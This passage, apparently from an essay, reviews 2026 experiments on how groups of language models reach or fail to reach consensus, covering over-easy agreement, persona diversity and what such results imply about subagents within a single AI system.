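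Rewriting a proposal seems to help even more. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had three models argue about moral dilemmas as people with different stakes in the outcome. The models reached full consensus in 6% of debates, and in 95% after a moderator rewrote the proposal to meet their objections. This looks like successful nemawashi, but some of the increase may come from a change in the voting options. In an earlier round the models could accept with modifications, but in the last they could only accept or reject, so models with reservations may have chosen whichever option was closer to their view.

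### Too little agreement and too much

Groups of models can fail to agree even when their members have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of Qwen3 models to settle on one of the numbers their members had started with. Only 41.6% of the groups without saboteurs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16, and most of the groups that failed ran out of time. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that models could coordinate only up to a certain group size, which depended on the model.

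The larger Qwen3 model succeeded 75.4% of the time when its prompt didn't mention saboteurs. Warning it that some might be present, although there were none, lowered that rate to 59.1%. This slightly supports Ngo's emphasis on trust, but a warning in a prompt is very different from a history of broken promises.

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) added a small conflict in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*. Thirty-six models in a network had 50 rounds to agree on one of two colours. Each model earned 20 pence if the group agreed on the colour that model preferred, 15 pence if it agreed on the other, and nothing if it didn't agree. Older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (8%). ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 (72%), though it played under fewer conditions. Human groups in similar experiments had succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time.

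ChatGPT 5.6-sol was the least likely to stick to a colour that most of its neighbours had rejected. It still failed in all 30 games played without messages on networks of tight clusters, where each cluster could agree within itself and get stuck. When neighbours could write to each other, it succeeded in 18 of 30 such games.

Jones and colleagues found that Mistral Large agents agreed in 28 of 30 games when each message went to everyone, but in only 13 when the agents could also write privately to single neighbours. Nemawashi also relies on private talks, but an organiser carries what he learns from one person to the next.

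Other groups agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave DeepSeek models the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The corresponding model groups did so 85.2% of the time in ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the models couldn't rely on the well-known answer, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

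*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that premature agreement is the more common fault. Among 2,677 records of groups that decided badly, 1,913 showed premature agreement and 834 showed switching between answers without settling. But easy agreement about a puzzle doesn't show what happens when one member would lose by agreeing. Ali's representatives, for example, never accepted an offer that harmed their group.

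### Separate models and parts of one

All these results are weak evidence about subagents. Each member of the group is a complete model that can read, plan and write, whereas a part of one agent may be able to do very little by itself. The researchers also give each model a goal and use software to enforce its veto, and these are the things most in doubt inside a single agent. Most of the games end within minutes, so they can't show whether a norm would survive years of disappointments.

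The members' interests may also be less separate than they look. In Shao's original puzzle, groups in chat mode reached full agreement 31% of the time when members couldn't see each other's messages and 87% of the time when they could, so most of their agreement came from the discussion. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed without seeing any messages. Members had little need to persuade each other, because copies of one model tend to reason their way to the same answer.

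Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, found something similar when models judged policies from different points of view, such as security or simplicity. When one model played every role, a measure of agreement among their first choices was 70.9% for a child welfare question and 46.0% for a housing question. When a different model played each role, it fell to 46.1% and 22.9%. Telling copies of a model to hold different values evidently doesn't make them fully independent.

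A group of different models has more to disagree about than a group of copies, but it is even less like a single agent. Copies are more like one agent because they share their training, but that may be the only reason they agree. Better evidence would come from a single system in which researchers could find a part with its own goal, remove its power to block decisions, and see whether the system's choices changed.
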